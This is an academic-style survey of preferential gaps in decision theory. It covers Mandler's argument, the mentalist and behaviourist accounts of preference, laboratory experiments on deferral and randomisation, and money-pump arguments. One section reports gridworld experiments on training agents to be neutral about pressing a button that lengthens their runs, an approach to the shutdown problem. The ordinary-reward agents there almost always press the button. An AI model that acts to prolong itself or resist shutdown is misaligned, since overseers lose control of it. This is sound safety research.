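In *A difficult choice in preference theory* (2001), the economist Michael Mandler argues that rationality implies completeness or transitivity, but not both, because a different idea of preference supports each. We can illustrate his argument with the customer who judges mint-chip better than mint but can't rank either against pistachio.

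1. Suppose that preference is choice. Her preferences are then automatically complete, as on the forced-choice definition.
2. Rationality gives her little reason to make her choices transitive. She might take mint when the alternative is pistachio, and pistachio when the alternative is mint-chip, even though she never takes mint over mint-chip. She has never passed up a flavour that she judged better than the one she took.
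3. Suppose instead that preference is judgement. Transitivity now has strong support, because someone who judges X better than Y and Y better than Z, but denies that X is better than Z, seems to contradict herself.
4. Rationality gives her little reason to have a judgement about every pair. She may have to pick a flavour, but that doesn't require her to judge it at least as good as the other, just as having to call a coin toss doesn't require her to believe that the coin will land heads.

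Someone defending both axioms can easily change the meaning of "prefer" halfway through. They might say that people's preferences are complete because people always choose in the end, and transitive because it makes no sense to think A better than B, B better than C and C better than A. Both observations are plausible, but the first is about what people choose and the second is about what they judge better, so they don't show that any one relation is both complete and transitive.

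Nineteenth-century economists had a reason to think that judgements are complete. As Mandler recalls in *Economics without Preferences*, they explained choice by the pleasure that goods deliver, so an agent could compare any two options by comparing amounts of pleasure. After the Second World War, theorists dropped this psychology but kept completeness as an axiom, and Mandler says they have never explained why an individual should satisfy it. The axiom had also become more demanding, because agents in modern models have to compare detailed plans for a lifetime of consumption, while the economist William Stanley Jevons had considered small problems, such as how to divide up the food on an ocean voyage.

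Mandler's argument requires a reason for transitivity that doesn't already assume completeness. Manzini and Mariotti (2004), in *How vague can one be?*, supply part of one by considering decisions that an agent leaves open. Their rule is that if she prefers A to B and C to D, she should prefer an open choice between A and C to an open choice between B and D. Whether she would pick B or D, she could do better by choosing from A and C. Now suppose her preferences run in a circle: she prefers pistachio to mint, mint to lemon, and lemon to pistachio.

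1. She prefers pistachio to mint and mint to lemon. By the rule, she should prefer an open choice between pistachio and mint to an open choice between mint and lemon.
2. She also prefers lemon to pistachio. By the rule again, she should prefer an open choice among pistachio, mint and lemon to an open choice among mint, lemon and pistachio.

These are the same choice, and she can't prefer it to itself, so preferences that obey the rule never form a circle. The derivation works even if she can't rank every pair. But it doesn't establish transitivity, because someone could prefer pistachio to mint and mint to lemon while having a gap between pistachio and lemon. To rule that out, Mandler has to rely on what "better" means.

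The claim that choices needn't be transitive is more open to attack. If the customer swapped mint-chip for pistachio and then pistachio for mint, she would end up with a flavour she judges worse than the one she started with. Mandler accepts that when people lack a ranking, choosing arbitrarily endangers the goals they do have, and he recommends staying with the status quo when they can't judge. The customer would then refuse the first swap. So she needs some policy for choosing, but it doesn't have to make her choices transitive.

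The argument also doesn't show that any rational person has a gap. If someone's judgements are complete and transitive, and she always takes what she judges better, her choices can have both properties too. A hedonist who thinks every pleasure has a place on one scale can therefore accept everything Mandler says about the two meanings and still believe in completeness. But the hedonist can't support that belief by pointing out that people always choose something.

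### The customer who follows the alphabet

Suppose the customer wants to stop holding up the queue, so she adopts the earlier ice cream program's rule and takes the flavour that comes first in the alphabet whenever her two weighings disagree. On Thornley's definition she now prefers mint to pistachio, as the program did. But she doesn't think the alphabet makes an ice cream any better, and her view of the two flavours hasn't changed. If a preference is an overall judgement, she still has a preferential gap.

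The sweetening test doesn't reveal this gap. Mint leads pistachio by 3 points on freshness and trails it by 4 on richness. If the shop improves the pistachio by the same amount on both weighings, she keeps taking the mint until the improvement exceeds 3 points, because only then is pistachio ahead on both. Her choices look as if she prefers mint by 3 points. But if the shop relabels the tub "buttery pistachio" without changing either recipe, she will take that instead, and keep taking it until the mint has improved by more than 4 points.

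A new label can also make her choices circular. Suppose the shop renames the mint with chocolate chips "royal mint". She takes mint over pistachio and pistachio over royal mint because of alphabetical order, but royal mint over mint because it is better on both weighings. Manzini and Mariotti describe the same problem for someone who ranks options by fairness and uses efficiency only when fairness doesn't rank them. Each standard is transitive, but using one to fill the gaps left by the other can produce a circle. On Thornley's definition, the new label has turned her complete ranking into a circle, while on a definition based on judgement she has one preference and two gaps under either label.

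A behaviourist can reply that her response to names is behaviour too. We could require her to take the mint under every pair of names before we say that she prefers it, and she would fail that test. But we need a reason to vary the names and not the recipes. The obvious reason is that she cares about the taste and not the name, which is a fact about her mind. The behaviourist might test for that with further choices. Given two tubs of mint with different names, she takes whichever one the shop has slightly improved, so she won't give up any quality for a name. This is good evidence, but we had to guess what she was thinking to know which choices to test.

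Even this evidence would disappear if her policy were instead to act always as though richness and freshness had equal weight. She would then take mint-chip over pistachio and pistachio over mint, so her choices would be complete, transitive and unaffected by labels. They would match those of someone who sincerely believes that the two qualities matter equally, but she regards the equal weights as a convenience and would just as happily have used others.

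*Choices without preferences* (2025) divides the theory of rational choice into a theory of preference and a theory of "implementation", which covers how people act when their preferences are incomplete. On this view, an arbitrary policy can be a sensible way to act on incomplete preferences if the agent applies it coherently. Equal weights meet this condition, but the alphabetical rule meets it only when the names happen to fall in a convenient order.

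The alphabetical rule also shows that Hausman's definition is ambiguous. He says that everything that influences choice, apart from beliefs and constraints, does so by influencing preferences. The rule influences her choices, so it would be part of her preferences, and she would have no gap. But he also says that a total evaluation depends on what the agent finds relevant, and she doesn't find the alphabet relevant to how good an ice cream is. We need the second version to distinguish having no ranking from having a way to choose without one.

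### Why someone can deny that gaps exist

Thornley could call gaps undeniable because his definition requires only that the agent's choices vary. If preference is a state of mind, someone can accept every fact about the customer's choices and still deny that she has a gap. Her own report is the most direct evidence that she has one, and she could be wrong.

She might still be making up her mind but think she has finished. She might also have a ranking that she hasn't discovered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such incompleteness "uniquely resolvable", because there is exactly one way to resolve it. Or she might be indifferent and describe it badly, since people say "I can't choose" about two identical doughnuts as well as about two careers.

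We should be able to tell these errors apart. If she is only hesitating, she should reach a ranking with more time. If she lacks information, learning about the flavours should help, and if she is indifferent, a noticeable sweetening should produce a preference. When none of this happens, a gap becomes the more likely explanation. Someone could still deny the gap by saying that she hasn't thought for long enough, but that begins to look implausible after she has eaten both flavours for years.

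An agent's report is weaker evidence of her preferences when she has never needed to rank the options. As the encyclopedia points out, someone who has to choose one of five objects and knows that she prefers A to all the others doesn't have to rank B, C, D and E. If we then ask her about C and D, she may make up an answer or report a gap that she could close with a minute's thought.

Wanting to postpone a decision isn't a reliable sign of a gap either. Manzini and Mariotti imagine a man, Mr Q, who is taking someone to a film and then dinner on a first date. He can't decide between a cheap bar, which might make him look stingy, and an expensive restaurant, which might look like trying too hard. One cinema is near such a bar, another is near such a restaurant, and a third is next to a place that offers both kinds of menu. He prefers either of the first two cinemas to the third, because being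 undecided about dinner would spoil the film for him. We would miss his indecision if we inferred it only from a wish to keep options open.

A person can also overlook a gap when she introspects. After a few years of choosing alphabetically, the customer may notice that she always buys mint and conclude that she must like it better. She might be right by then, if the habit has changed her taste. But if it hasn't, she is inferring a preference from her choices, as an observer would, with the same risk of error.

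### Mentalists and behaviourists in economics

In economics, this is part of an older dispute about whether preferences are mental at all. Guala (2019), in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental*, dates the dispute to the end of the nineteenth century and attributes its revival to the rise of behavioural economics. In 2008, the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a "mindless economics", which keeps the theory of choice separate from psychology. Dietrich and List defend mentalism against this view, but they don't want economists to replace preferences with brain processes, because they think mental states explain behaviour at a different level.

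The mentalists' main argument appeals to mistaken beliefs. In Guala's version, Vincent has dinner at Pizza Bella Napoli because he prefers it to Pizza Vesuvio. Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio but also goes to Pizza Bella Napoli, because he wrongly thinks Pizza Vesuvio is closed.

*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma 2020) replies that this shows only that descriptions of the options have to include beliefs. If Tony thinks Pizza Vesuvio is closed, we shouldn't model him as choosing between the two restaurants, and where he eats doesn't reveal which he prefers. On this view, preferences can still consist in choices. Hausman answers that nobody can then observe what the two men are choosing, because watching them doesn't show which of them believes that Pizza Vesuvio is closed.

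Hausman also asks what the behaviourist should say about choices that never arise. He has never had to choose between bran flakes and toast with marmalade. If preferring toast means actually choosing it over bran flakes, he has no preference between them, or between any other pair of breakfasts he has never been offered. If it means never choosing bran flakes when toast is available, he prefers toast, but he also prefers bran flakes for the same reason. To avoid both results, we have to ask what Hausman would choose if he believed he had the choice. He thinks a disposition that depends on a belief in this way is already a mental preference.

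The dispute continues. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, argues against recent attempts to revive the behavioural view, including Thoma's. Guala rejects both sides. He thinks preferences are dispositions that depend on beliefs, and that very different mechanisms can produce the same disposition. After food poisoning, Tony avoids pepperoni pizza first because of a gut feeling, then because he remembers being ill, and eventually out of habit. Guala counts all three as the same preference. But if Tony's habit counts, it is hard to see why the customer's alphabetical habit doesn't count as a preference for mint.

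Guala's best evidence comes from agents that aren't individual people. He describes a hiring committee whose three members rank the candidates differently:

| Member | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Smith | Jones | Brown |
| 2 | Brown | Smith | Jones |
| 3 | Jones | Brown | Smith |

Suppose a three-member committee prefers Smith to Jones, Jones to Brown, and Brown to Smith, each by two votes to one. Its preferences are complete but circular because of its voting rule, not a mental process. A voting rule can also produce gaps. If the committee ranked one candidate above another only when all three members agreed, it would have a gap between every pair, even though no member has any gaps. Hausman concedes that preferences defined as states of mind are limited to agents with the right mental capacities, while Guala's account also covers committees, other animals and robots.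 So we can't infer from a committee's gap whether a person could have one in her own judgement.

The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* argues that there is no sharp distinction between mentalist and behavioural answers, and that the hypotheses of mentalists like Dietrich and List amount to claims about which inputs lead to which outputs. This is a problem for anyone who defines a preference purely by its role in producing choices. It is less of a problem for Hausman's definition if we understand that definition in terms of what the agent finds relevant, because the customer who uses equal weights for convenience and the one who believes in them can make exactly the same choices.

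### Is the disagreement only about a word?

Guala calls the controversy "only partly terminological". To look for the part that isn't, we can describe the alphabetical customer without the word "preference". Everyone could agree that her two weighings conflict, that she has no exchange rate between them, and that she takes the mint because of her rule. If people who agree on all this still argue about whether she prefers mint, they disagree only about what "prefers" means.

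Part of the disagreement between Thornley and his online critic is like this. The critic can accept that people might choose flavours in the way Thornley describes, and still doubt that a fully informed person would ever fail to judge one option better or both equally good. That doubt doesn't depend on what we call a preference. Several other questions also remain once we fix a definition:

- **Does anyone have a gap in the chosen sense?** If preference is reliable choice, we need to know how people would choose on repeated occasions. If it is an overall judgement, we need to know whether people who have considered everything they think relevant always reach a ranking.
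- **Would the gap survive perfect information?** Someone whose taste fluctuates might keep varying her choices however much she knew. For a gap in judgement, this is the earlier question of whether there is an exchange rate to discover.
- **Is the gap a failure of rationality?** Failing to choose and failing to judge are different failures, and a reason to avoid one may not be a reason to avoid the other.
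- **What is good for the person who has it?** Her reliable choices may not show what would make her better or worse off.

The question about rationality might not have a single answer. In *What to make of intransitive preferences?*, Veit (2024) denies that there is one true theory of rationality that could settle whether axioms like transitivity are correct, and recommends using different concepts for different purposes. But someone who takes this view still has to decide which purpose matters in a given case, and that choice has practical consequences.

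Suppose the shop promised the alphabetical customer a mint ice cream, has run out, and gives her a pistachio instead. If her reliable choices show what is good for her, she is worse off, and the shop would have to improve the pistachio by more than 3 points to make up for it. If her own judgement is what counts, she isn't worse off, though we can't say she is exactly as well off either. Mandler raises the same difficulty for governments that want to compensate people harmed by economic change. People who can't rank their options may choose a safe or familiar one without thinking it better, so governments can't infer from their choices how much compensation they need. He suggests giving them the opportunity to make the same trades as before, which doesn't require knowing their preferences.

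The choice of theory matters in a similar way for people who keep what they already have. Mandler (2004) notes in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered* that behavioural economists usually explain this by letting a person's preferences change with what she owns, in effect treating her as a different agent whenever she acquires something. We then can't say whether her decisions make her better or worse off, because she has no fixed preferences to judge them by. If she instead has stable preferences with gaps, we can say that swapping mint for mint-chip makes her better off, though we can't say the same about swapping mint for pistachio.

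## Experiments that try to tell gaps from ties

Mandler's explanation of why people keep what they own works only if they have preferential gaps, and economists have tried to test in the laboratory whether they do. The main difficulty is that standard experiments make people choose even when they have no preference.

### What choices alone can establish

Suppose someone takes pistachio over mint. Offering her the same choice again helps a little. If she then takes mint, she doesn't choose pistachio reliably, but she could still have either a gap or a tie. If she keeps taking pistachio, a preference becomes more likely but never certain. Someone who takes mint 3 per cent of the time still has about a 4.8 per cent chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of taking pistachio 100 times in a row. So after such a run, at 95 per cent confidence, we can rule out only a rate of mint choices above about 3 per cent. Lowering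 that limit to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 pistachio choices in a row.

This calculation also assumes that each choice is independent of the others, which is doubtful if the person remembers what she ordered last time. Thornley's definition of preference allows no exceptions, so no finite run of choices can establish that she has a preference.

Researchers often have only one choice from each of many people. In *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, Beresteanu and Rigotti (2021) work out what we can infer from such data. If 60 per cent of voters choose a candidate, the share who prefer her could be anything from 0 to 60 per cent, because some or all of her voters may have been unable to rank the candidates. To learn more, we need something that changes people's choices without changing their preferences, such as the order of names on the ballot.

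Suppose a candidate in a two-person race gets 55 per cent of the vote where her name is listed first and 51 per cent where it is listed second, in districts with similar voters. Anyone who prefers her will vote for her in either position, so at most 51 per cent prefer her. Her opponent gets only 45 per cent when listed second, so for the same reason at most 45 per cent prefer the opponent. At least 4 per cent therefore prefer neither.

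Beresteanu and Rigotti apply the method to Lorain County's results in two 2018 races for the Ohio Supreme Court. The order of the candidates varied between precincts, and the ballot didn't name their parties. The order had a small but noticeable effect on the estimates, and more than 20 per cent of the people who went to the polls skipped these races. However, the method assumes that exact indifference is too improbable to matter, so the 4 per cent in the example could be indifferent. They could also know nothing about either candidate, which seems quite likely when the ballot leaves out the party.

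Other experiments let people avoid or postpone choosing. The experimenter then has to rule out reasons for doing so other than a preferential gap. People might be indifferent, know too little about the options, want flexibility in case their tastes change, or enjoy leaving things to chance.

### Paying to postpone a choice

In 2006, Danan and the economist Anthony Ziegelmeyer tested whether people would give up money to postpone a choice. According to *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022), people could commit to a lottery or to a sum of cash, with a small bonus added to the prizes, or keep both options and choose a week later without the bonus. Danan and Ziegelmeyer took someone to have a gap if she gave up the bonus to keep both options.

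An indifferent person would lose by waiting. If the lottery and the cash are worth the same to her, either one with the bonus is worth more than anything she can choose next week. Someone who likes randomising also has little reason to wait if both options with the bonus are available together, because she can toss a coin between them today.

But a person might wait because she expects her tastes to change. Suppose the cash is worth 10 to her, and the lottery will be worth 8 or 12, with equal chances, depending on how adventurous she feels next week. Today both options are worth 10. If she waits, she can take the cash if the lottery is worth 8 and the lottery if it is worth 12, which gives her 11 on average. A bonus worth 0.5 for choosing now won't persuade her, even though she has complete preferences today and will have them next week.

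In two experiments at the University of St Andrews, Costa-Gomes and colleagues studied postponement using five headsets that cost about the same but were hard to compare. For example, the only wireless one came from the least familiar brand. Each person saw all 26 menus of two to five headsets. One group had to choose from every menu, while the other could answer "I'm not choosing now". At the end, each person made a final choice from one of her menus, picked at random, and one person in four won the headset she chose. Winners who had first postponed choosing from that menu lost £1 of a £7 payment in the first experiment and 50 pence of an £8 payment in the second.

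Of the 154 people in the analysis who could postpone, 35 per cent did so at least once, and these people postponed on about 12 menus each. Indifference is a poor explanation, because an indifferent person would gain nothing by paying to postpone. The hope of learning more doesn't explain it well either. People could try the headsets before the final choice in the first experiment but not in the second, and the rates of postponement didn't differ significantly. Still, people in the second experiment knew the headsets only from an online retailer's short descriptions. They may have failed to rank two headsets because they didn't know how either one sounded, and postponed even though waiting wouldn't tell them.

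The design also does not rule out that some participants waited because they wanted to keep their options open. Switching headsets after choosing one cost £4 in the first experiment and £6 in the second. Waiting cost 50 pence in the second experiment, so it was the better choice for anyone who saw more than a one in twelve chance that she would later want to switch badly enough to pay £6. In the first experiment, the corresponding chance was one in four.

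More troublingly, 58 people in the first experiment postponed at least once when the menu had a single headset and there was nothing to decide. Costa-Gomes and colleagues excluded these people, which left 86 in that group, and report that their main results hold without the exclusion. But if so many people will risk £1 to postpone a choice from one option, some of the other postponements may have had little to do with comparing headsets. The second experiment had no single-headset menus, so the researchers couldn't identify such people there.

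The pattern of choices gives better evidence. One person chose headset V from a menu of V, W and Y, chose Z from a menu of Z, W and Y, and postponed when the menu was V and Z. We would expect this if she preferred both V and Z to W and Y but had a gap between V and Z. Costa-Gomes and colleagues compared this kind of model, in which people choose only when they prefer one option to all the rest, with a model of complete preferences. The model with gaps fitted better for 81 per cent of those who postponed, but the comparison favours it because every postponement counts as a mistake under the model with complete preferences. The model with gaps also fitted 30 per cent of them perfectly across 26 menus, which is stronger evidence.

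Forcing people to choose also seemed to make their choices less consistent. In the group that could postpone, 71 per cent made active choices that never contradicted one another, compared with 57 per cent in the group that had to choose. Part of this difference could arise because people who postpone make fewer choices and so have fewer chances to contradict themselves. But answers to a questionnaire about indecisiveness suggest that this doesn't explain all of it. Among the most indecisive third of people, 78 per cent were consistent when they could postpone and 47 per cent when they couldn't. Among the most decisive third, the figures were 72 and 70 per cent. We would expect this pattern if indecisive people have more gaps.

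### Leaving the choice to chance

Someone with a gap might be willing to let a coin decide, but so might someone who is indifferent or likes randomising. *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022) reports that about 70 per cent of subjects varied their answers when the economists Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva asked them the same question several times. Many of the subjects were also willing to pay a small amount for a random choice. Neither a gap nor a tie gives a reason to pay for this, so these people seem to have preferred the coin toss itself.

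Qiu (2016), in *Completing incomplete preferences*, let people set the odds. They could divide the chances between €20 in a month and a smaller or equal sum paid immediately. The median chance that people gave to the delayed payment fell as the immediate payment rose:

| Immediate payment | Median chance given to the delayed €20 |
|---|---|
| €15 or less | 100% |
| €16 | 95.5% |
| €17 | 87% |
| €18 | 65% |
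| €19 | 45% |
| €20 | 0% |

Someone who is indifferent when the immediate payment is €18 should take €19. The medians don't describe any one person's choices, but mixing was too common to be explained by people who happened to be exactly indifferent.

Qiu explains the mixing with a set of utility functions and a cautious way of combining them. Suppose the delayed payment scores 8.5 on one utility function and 4 on another, while the immediate payment scores 6 on both. The person weights the two functions equally but takes the square root of each score before averaging, so low scores count for more. She then does best by giving the delayed payment a 60 per cent chance. This procedure also gives her a single number for every other option, so by the time she chooses, she ranks them all. We can infer the width of the original gap from her mixing only if Qiu is right about how she completed her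 preferences, because someone who had always had complete preferences and liked to mix could have chosen the same odds.

Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl (2019) tried to separate gaps from a liking for randomisation. According to Costa-Gomes and colleagues, Cettolin and Riedl gave people a series of choices between a lottery with known odds and a bet with unknown odds, both with the same two possible payoffs. People could take either one or let a random device choose. Half of them used the device more than once.

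The amounts stayed the same, so only better odds could make the lottery more attractive. Better odds would break a tie, so indifference does not easily explain repeated use of the device. Cettolin and Riedl also show that this behaviour conflicts with standard models in which people dislike unknown odds but have complete preferences.

In a later experiment, they asked people to pay a small amount to use the device. Among people who had used it more than once, about a third were always willing to pay, which suggests that they liked randomising, and half were never willing. If the two experiments drew on similar people, about a quarter of everyone tested used the device repeatedly without valuing it, as someone with a gap might. But the gap could be the kind Bewley described, which would close if people learned the odds of the bet.

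### Choosing several options at once

In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) showed 138 people 50 menus, each with two to four pairs of gift cards worth £20 a pair, and let them tick as many pairs as they liked. One menu counted at the end. Anyone who had ticked every pair on it received one at random. Anyone who had ticked only some then chose one pair from the menu, and lost half of a £2.40 payment if they chose a pair they hadn't ticked.

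People ticked both options on 16 per cent of the two-option menus. Gerasimou then looked for the complete ranking that best fitted each person's choices. The fit was reasonably good for 100 people, 83 of whom had at least one tie in their ranking.

These results don't separate ties from gaps, because the analysis assumes that everyone can rank any two options. A person with a gap between the bookshop cards and the restaurant cards might tick both because she has no reason to leave either out, or because she enjoys the draw, and Gerasimou's method would record a tie. On menus of three or four, she can tick several and keep her options open without giving anything up. Gerasimou suggests that some people without clear preferences may have ticked more options unsystematically, since those who ticked the most tended to be less consistent. Adding a pound to one of two pairs that someone had ticked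 would help to identify people with gaps, because someone with a tie would stop ticking the other pair.

### Asking people whether they know

Nielsen and Rigotti offered separate answers for gaps and ties. In their main experiment, 639 people online compared gambles on whether an online dictionary's word of the day in three days' time would be a verb. One gamble paid $11 for a verb and $9 otherwise, and another paid $2 for a verb and $14 otherwise. Each person compared each of these two gambles with a range of others. They could rank either gamble higher, rank them "exactly the same", or answer "I don't know how I rank Gambles 1 and 2".

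Paying people according to such answers is difficult because, if the experimenter tosses a coin whenever someone answers "I don't know", people who like randomising will give that answer too. Nielsen and Rigotti instead used the answers to estimate what each person would choose in a question she never saw, and paid her based on that estimate. The estimate used rankings and ties but left out "don't know" answers. People could therefore improve it by reporting any ranking they had, and avoid distorting it by answering "I don't know" instead of guessing when they had none. One in ten people received a bonus, which averaged $12.10.

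About 39 per cent of participants answered "I don't know" at least once, but those who did gave that answer in only 3.3 of their 50 comparisons on average. Participants as a whole gave it in about 3 per cent of comparisons.

People seem to have distinguished a gap from a tie. When a gamble appeared against itself, 93 per cent called it a tie and fewer than 1 per cent said they didn't know. They also tended to report ties between gambles with similar payments and gaps between gambles with very different ones. Nielsen and Rigotti add that people who couldn't rank two gambles seldom ranked a clearly better version of one below the other. But a person with a tie would behave the same way, so this doesn't help separate gaps from ties.

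Not knowing the odds explains little of why people report gaps. Among people unsure how likely a verb was, 43 per cent reported a gap, compared with 36 per cent of those who were sure. Nielsen and Rigotti then repeated the experiment with about 300 new people and told them the odds, which were one third for some and one half for others. In this group, 37 per cent reported a gap, almost the same share as before.

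Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that most of the gaps come from people's tastes, especially how they feel about risk. If the chance of a verb is one third, the gamble on $14 or $2 pays $10 on average, while the gamble on $9 or $11 pays about $9.67 but is much safer. Someone might know the odds exactly and still have no settled view about how much money to give up for safety, like the person who can't weigh richness against freshness.

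However, these people knew the odds but did not have perfect information. If they had known which word would come up, they would have taken the larger sum. The experiment is evidence that gaps can survive full knowledge of the probabilities, but it doesn't show whether any would remain for a person who also knew the outcome. The headset experiments involve goods that a person could know thoroughly and still struggle to rank, but none of the participants knew the headsets that well.

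People can also have a ranking without knowing it. In another version, Nielsen and Rigotti replaced some payments with unknown amounts or with needlessly complicated formulas. About half of the people answered "I don't know" for each pair of formulas, and 76 per cent gave that answer at least once. This shows that people will use the answer when they have reason to, but also that they use it for sums they can't work out, where better arithmetic might have revealed a preference.

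Nielsen and Rigotti also gave the same people the same comparisons without the last two answers. In 14 per cent of the cases where someone had reported a strict preference, she chose the other gamble when forced to choose. These reversals were most common for the comparisons where other people most often answered "I don't know". Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that reversals reveal gaps people aren't aware of, and if we count them, 98 per cent of people have incomplete preferences. This figure is much less persuasive than the 39 per cent, because a person with a complete ranking who sometimes misjudges it will also reverse herself most often when the comparison is difficult. Nielsen and Rigotti accept that their data can't exclude random variation of this kind.

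Earlier studies, which Nielsen and Rigotti review, found very different shares of people who were undecided. In the 1980s, Michèle Cohen and colleagues allowed the answer "I do not know" and chose for anyone who gave it, and about 10 per cent showed indecision. In 2015, Robin Cubitt and colleagues asked people to compare a lottery with a rising sum of money and mark where they were unsure, and 87 per cent marked at least one sum. Participants also had to name a single sum at which they would switch, and only that sum affected their payment, so they could exaggerate or hide their doubts without changing what they were paid. Because the results range from 10 to 87 per cent, it makes little sense to ask what share of people have gaps without naming the method and the options.

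The methods also differ in which rival explanations they exclude:

| What people do | Indifference | Ignorance of the options | Keeping options open | Liking for randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give up a bonus to choose a week later | excluded | excluded | not excluded | probably excluded |
| Pay to postpone a choice of headset | excluded | not excluded | not excluded | excluded |
| Use a random device repeatedly, but never pay for it | excluded | not excluded | excluded | excluded |
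| Tick several gift cards | not excluded | mostly excluded | excluded only on menus of two | not excluded |
| Answer "I don't know" when the odds are known | excluded | excluded, except for the outcome | excluded | excluded |

The last method does best, but it depends more than the others on people accurately reporting what they think. Nielsen and Rigotti told participants little about how the estimate worked, and admit that answering honestly may not be the best strategy for someone with unusual beliefs about it.

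### Whether practice closes gaps

If people form preferences as they think, gaps should shrink over an experiment even without new information. Costa-Gomes and colleagues looked for this in the headset data and found mixed evidence. People who could postpone were about as likely to do so late in the sequence as early on, so their apparent gaps didn't shrink.

People who had to choose did become more consistent. Their odds of making a choice that conflicted with their best-fitting ranking fell by about 5 per cent with each new menu. At that rate, the odds would fall to a little over a quarter of their starting level after 25 more menus. They received no new information about the headsets, so Costa-Gomes and colleagues suggest that they were learning their preferences by introspection.

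They may have been, but growing consistency can have other causes. Someone who can't rank two headsets might adopt a rule, as the alphabetical customer did, and take the better-known brand whenever she is stuck. The people who could postpone needed such a rule less, which might explain why they kept postponing. A single session also leaves little time for reflection, and someone who had used both headsets for a year might well have found a preference.

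### Training artificial agents to choose variably

Thornley and colleagues tested his training proposal on simple agents that collected coins in small grids. In their main example, a run lasts four moves, but the agent can step on a button that adds four more. The best coin within reach is worth 2 on a short run and 3 on a long one.

Some agents received an ordinary reward, equal to the value of the coins. For others, Thornley and his colleagues grouped the runs into series of 64 and multiplied the reward by 0.9 for every earlier run of the same length in the series, with a further adjustment that was the same for both lengths. They also scaled the rewards so that the best short run and the best long run earned the same at the start of a series. If an agent had made seven long runs and three short ones, a long run would earn 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, of what an equally good short run would.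 Since the agents couldn't observe their position in a series, they did best by choosing each length with a probability of one half.

Thornley and his colleagues measured usefulness and neutrality. Usefulness is the share of the available coin value that an agent can expect to collect, given the length of its run. Neutrality is the entropy of its choice of length, which is 0 if it always chooses the same length and 1 if it chooses each half the time. After about 131,000 runs, the agents with the ordinary reward pressed the button almost every time. The agents with the reduced reward pressed it about half the time and reliably took the best coin for whichever length they had chosen. Both kinds of agent scored close to the maximum for usefulness and learned about equally fast.

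This suggests that training for variable choice reduces performance only slightly, at least in small grids. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that technical proposals for making agents accept shutdown would greatly reduce their performance. Experiments with a few coins in a grid can't settle whether that is true of agents with harder tasks.

To show that the agents have gaps and not ties, we need to know whether they still choose both run lengths when one option improves. In a further trial, Thornley and his colleagues dropped the scaling and varied the value of the long run's coin from 0.1 to 10, while keeping the short run's coin at 1. Neutrality remained above 0.5 throughout, but even an agent that takes one length 89 per cent of the time has a neutrality of about 0.5. The agents also learned their behaviour with the unequal coins already in place. A stricter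 sweetening test would improve the coin on one route after training and check whether the agent still chose both lengths.

Even if the agent passed, it would have a gap only in the behavioural sense. These agents store a table of probabilities, one for each move from each situation, and training adjusts them. An agent presses the button half the time because its table gives the moves that lead there a combined probability of one half. Nothing in the table corresponds to weighing a long run against a short one and failing to rank them.

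## Whether agents with gaps can be led into losses

An agent that chooses at random whenever it has a preferential gap can end up with something worse than an option it turned down. The best-known argument that rational preferences must be complete starts from this possibility. In a money pump, an agent makes a series of choices and ends up paying for something it could have kept for free. If the agent knew every choice in advance and still lost, its preferences seem to be at fault. The argument needs this condition because anyone can lose money to a better-informed trader.

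### A dollar lost in two swaps

Take the owner of the Fabergé egg again. She prefers the egg to the egg less a dollar, but she has a gap between the wedding album and each of them. A trader makes her two offers:

1. She can keep the egg or swap it for the album.
2. If she takes the album, she can keep it or swap it for the egg less a dollar.

Chang suggested this pump in 1997, and *Money-Pump Arguments* examines it in detail. If the owner tosses a coin each time, she has a 50 per cent chance of keeping the egg, and a 25 per cent chance each of ending with the album or with the egg less a dollar. If she went through ten such pumps with different goods, she would have about a 6 per cent chance (0.75¹⁰) of never losing anything.

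The pump works only on agents with gaps. Someone who was indifferent between the egg and the album could make the first swap but would refuse the second, because the missing dollar would make them prefer what they already had.

But this pump doesn't force the owner to lose. Gustafsson calls a pump forcing if rationality requires the agent to go along with it at every step. Here the owner could refuse either swap without acting against a preference. The trader also risks giving up his album for her egg, which he might not want. Gustafsson concedes that this makes the pump a poor way to exploit anyone.

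The economist Peter Hammond described a variant in which the owner can't avoid the danger at the first step. She has to pick which of two choices to face later, one between the album and the egg less a dollar, the other between the egg and the album less a dollar. Whichever she picks, she might end up with an item less a dollar after giving up the chance to have that same item without the loss. This happens half the time if she tosses a coin at the second step, but she is never forced into it.

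### Gustafsson's forcing pump

To build a pump that does force the agent, Gustafsson first argues that the owner should never make the first swap:

1. Making both swaps is irrational, since she ends with the egg less a dollar when she could have kept the egg.
2. If a sequence of choices is irrational, and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one choice in the sequence is irrational.
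3. The second swap isn't irrational. The egg is no longer available by then, and she doesn't prefer the album to the egg less a dollar. Only the options still open should guide her, a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability.
4. So if she makes both swaps, the first one is irrational.
5. Whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent in fact does later. So the first swap is irrational even if she then keeps the album.

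As a general precaution, an agent should not give up an option for a later choice that might leave it with a soured version of that option, unless it would prefer the alternative to the soured version. An owner who follows this rule keeps her egg and is safe from the first pump. Gustafsson's stronger pump exploits this caution. She again starts with the egg and receives up to four offers, which end as soon as she accepts one.

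| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | egg less $1 | she gets offer 2 |
| 2 | egg less $2 | she gets offer 3 |
| 3 | album | she gets offer 4 |
| 4 | album less $1 | she keeps the egg |

She reasons backwards from offer 4, where she has a gap between the egg and the album less $1 and so might take either. Refusing offer 3 could therefore leave her with the album less $1, and couldn't get her anything she prefers to the album, so Precaution requires her to accept the album. This means that at offer 2 she is effectively choosing between the egg less $2 and the album, and she might take either. She therefore expects that refusing offer 1 could leave her with the egg less $2 and couldn't get her anything she prefers to the egg less $1, so Precaution requires her to accept. She pays $1 and has the egg, which she could have kept for free by refusing all four offers.

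The pump also works only if the gap remains when either option is made slightly worse. Gustafsson assumes that rationality requires this, because perplexity about a comparison should be symmetrical. He also has to assume that an agent whose preferences lead it into such a loss has irrational preferences. His arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so they depend on this result.

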